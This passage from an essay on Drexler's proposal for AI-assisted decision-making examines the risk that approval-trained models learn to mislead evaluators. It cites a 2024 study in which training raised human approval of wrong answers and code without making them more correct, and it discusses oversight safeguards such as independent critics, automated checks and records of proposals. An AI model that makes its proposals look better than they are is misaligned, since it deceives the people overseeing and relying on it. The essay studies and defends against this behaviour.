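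The model describes roles without specifying how capable the systems in them are. Drexler writes that very capable AI models could fill any or all of these roles. So the people who decide may face proposals from systems that understand the subject far better than they do.

Among the readers who raised objections in the comments on Drexler's essay, one thought that an organisation with so many people would be too slow. The same reader asked what the proposal adds to giving an existing organisation AI tools. This seems a fair question, since a company that asks three chatbots for plans and has a committee compare them is already doing much of what Drexler proposes. Part of the answer is that Drexler's separation of roles is meant to stop the company from using one model for everything, including the criticism.

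### Proposals that win approval without deserving it

A more serious objection is that the proposals may be persuasive instead of good. In the earlier calculation, the resident's errors were random. But developers train AI systems on people's approval, and a system can earn approval either by improving its proposals or by making them look better than they are. If the second is easier, training will favour it, even though nobody intended this. The resident's errors are then no longer random, and the resident may overrate every option in the set.

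Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with the usual kind of training, using a reward model or another automatic score. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program. They didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after training.

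| Task | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct after training than before. In the second row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, and they had also become more confident in their mistakes.

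The experiment used small models that are now several years old, and people with more time would probably have caught more errors. Participants also judged one output at a time. Seeing two contradictory answers might have made them look more closely, so a set could offer some protection, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. If the same training produced every answer in the set, the answers may all be equally convincing. In the 2025 trial of research ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. That result also fits the objection, although those reviewers may have overrated the ideas for other reasons.

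The objection convinces me that people shouldn't rely on approval alone. It doesn't show that they should stop choosing, because a single proposal from the same system would be just as persuasive, and the evaluator would have nothing to compare it with.

### Replies to the objection

One safeguard is to use independent systems to write and criticise the proposals. Suppose each critic misses 20% of serious flaws. If three critics miss flaws independently, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time. But suppose half of each critic's misses are flaws that none of them can detect, perhaps because they were all trained on similar data. Then all three miss about 10% of flaws, and adding more critics hardly helps. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, because they often give similar answers. A planner could include one plan from ordinary optimisation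 software and one from a local engineer, since neither depends on a chatbot's training.

Another response is to use separate software to check every claim that the model covers. The software can recalculate a plan's cost and confirm that it meets the constraints, however well the proposal reads. In the programming experiment, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, while the full check used 34 on average and caught faults that the reviewers had missed. Such checks can't predict whether the town will like living with the plan, but they let the evaluator spend their limited time on that question instead of on the arithmetic.

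The evaluator should also be able to answer "none of these". This option offers limited protection, because the best-looking plan in a bad set can still look good. If five plans are equally poor and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-rated plan will look about 4.7 points better than it is, on average. With twenty plans, it will look about 7.5 points better. It therefore helps to write down what an acceptable plan must achieve before seeing any proposals. If no plan meets those requirements, the planner should ask a different source for proposals, since the same system may return the same plans with better explanations.

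Finally, people can compare what each proposal promised with what happened. One of Drexler's readers worried that even well-behaved systems would face strong pressure to win larger budgets. Another replied that keeping a record of every proposal lets people stop using a system once they catch it deceiving them. This works only if somebody checks the record and the harm shows up while people can still act on it. Carrying out a plan in small steps, as Drexler recommends, gives people results to check before they have spent the whole budget.

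A disappointing result doesn't prove that a system is misleading people, because the optimizer's curse produces disappointment even from honest estimates. In the first row of the earlier table, the resident should expect to lose about 3.3 of the apparent gain. That loss varies between decisions by about as much as its average, so a town that builds one sewage works can conclude very little from being disappointed. A hospital that plans hundreds of treatments a year could work out how much disappointment to expect, and investigate any system whose plans fall short by much more.
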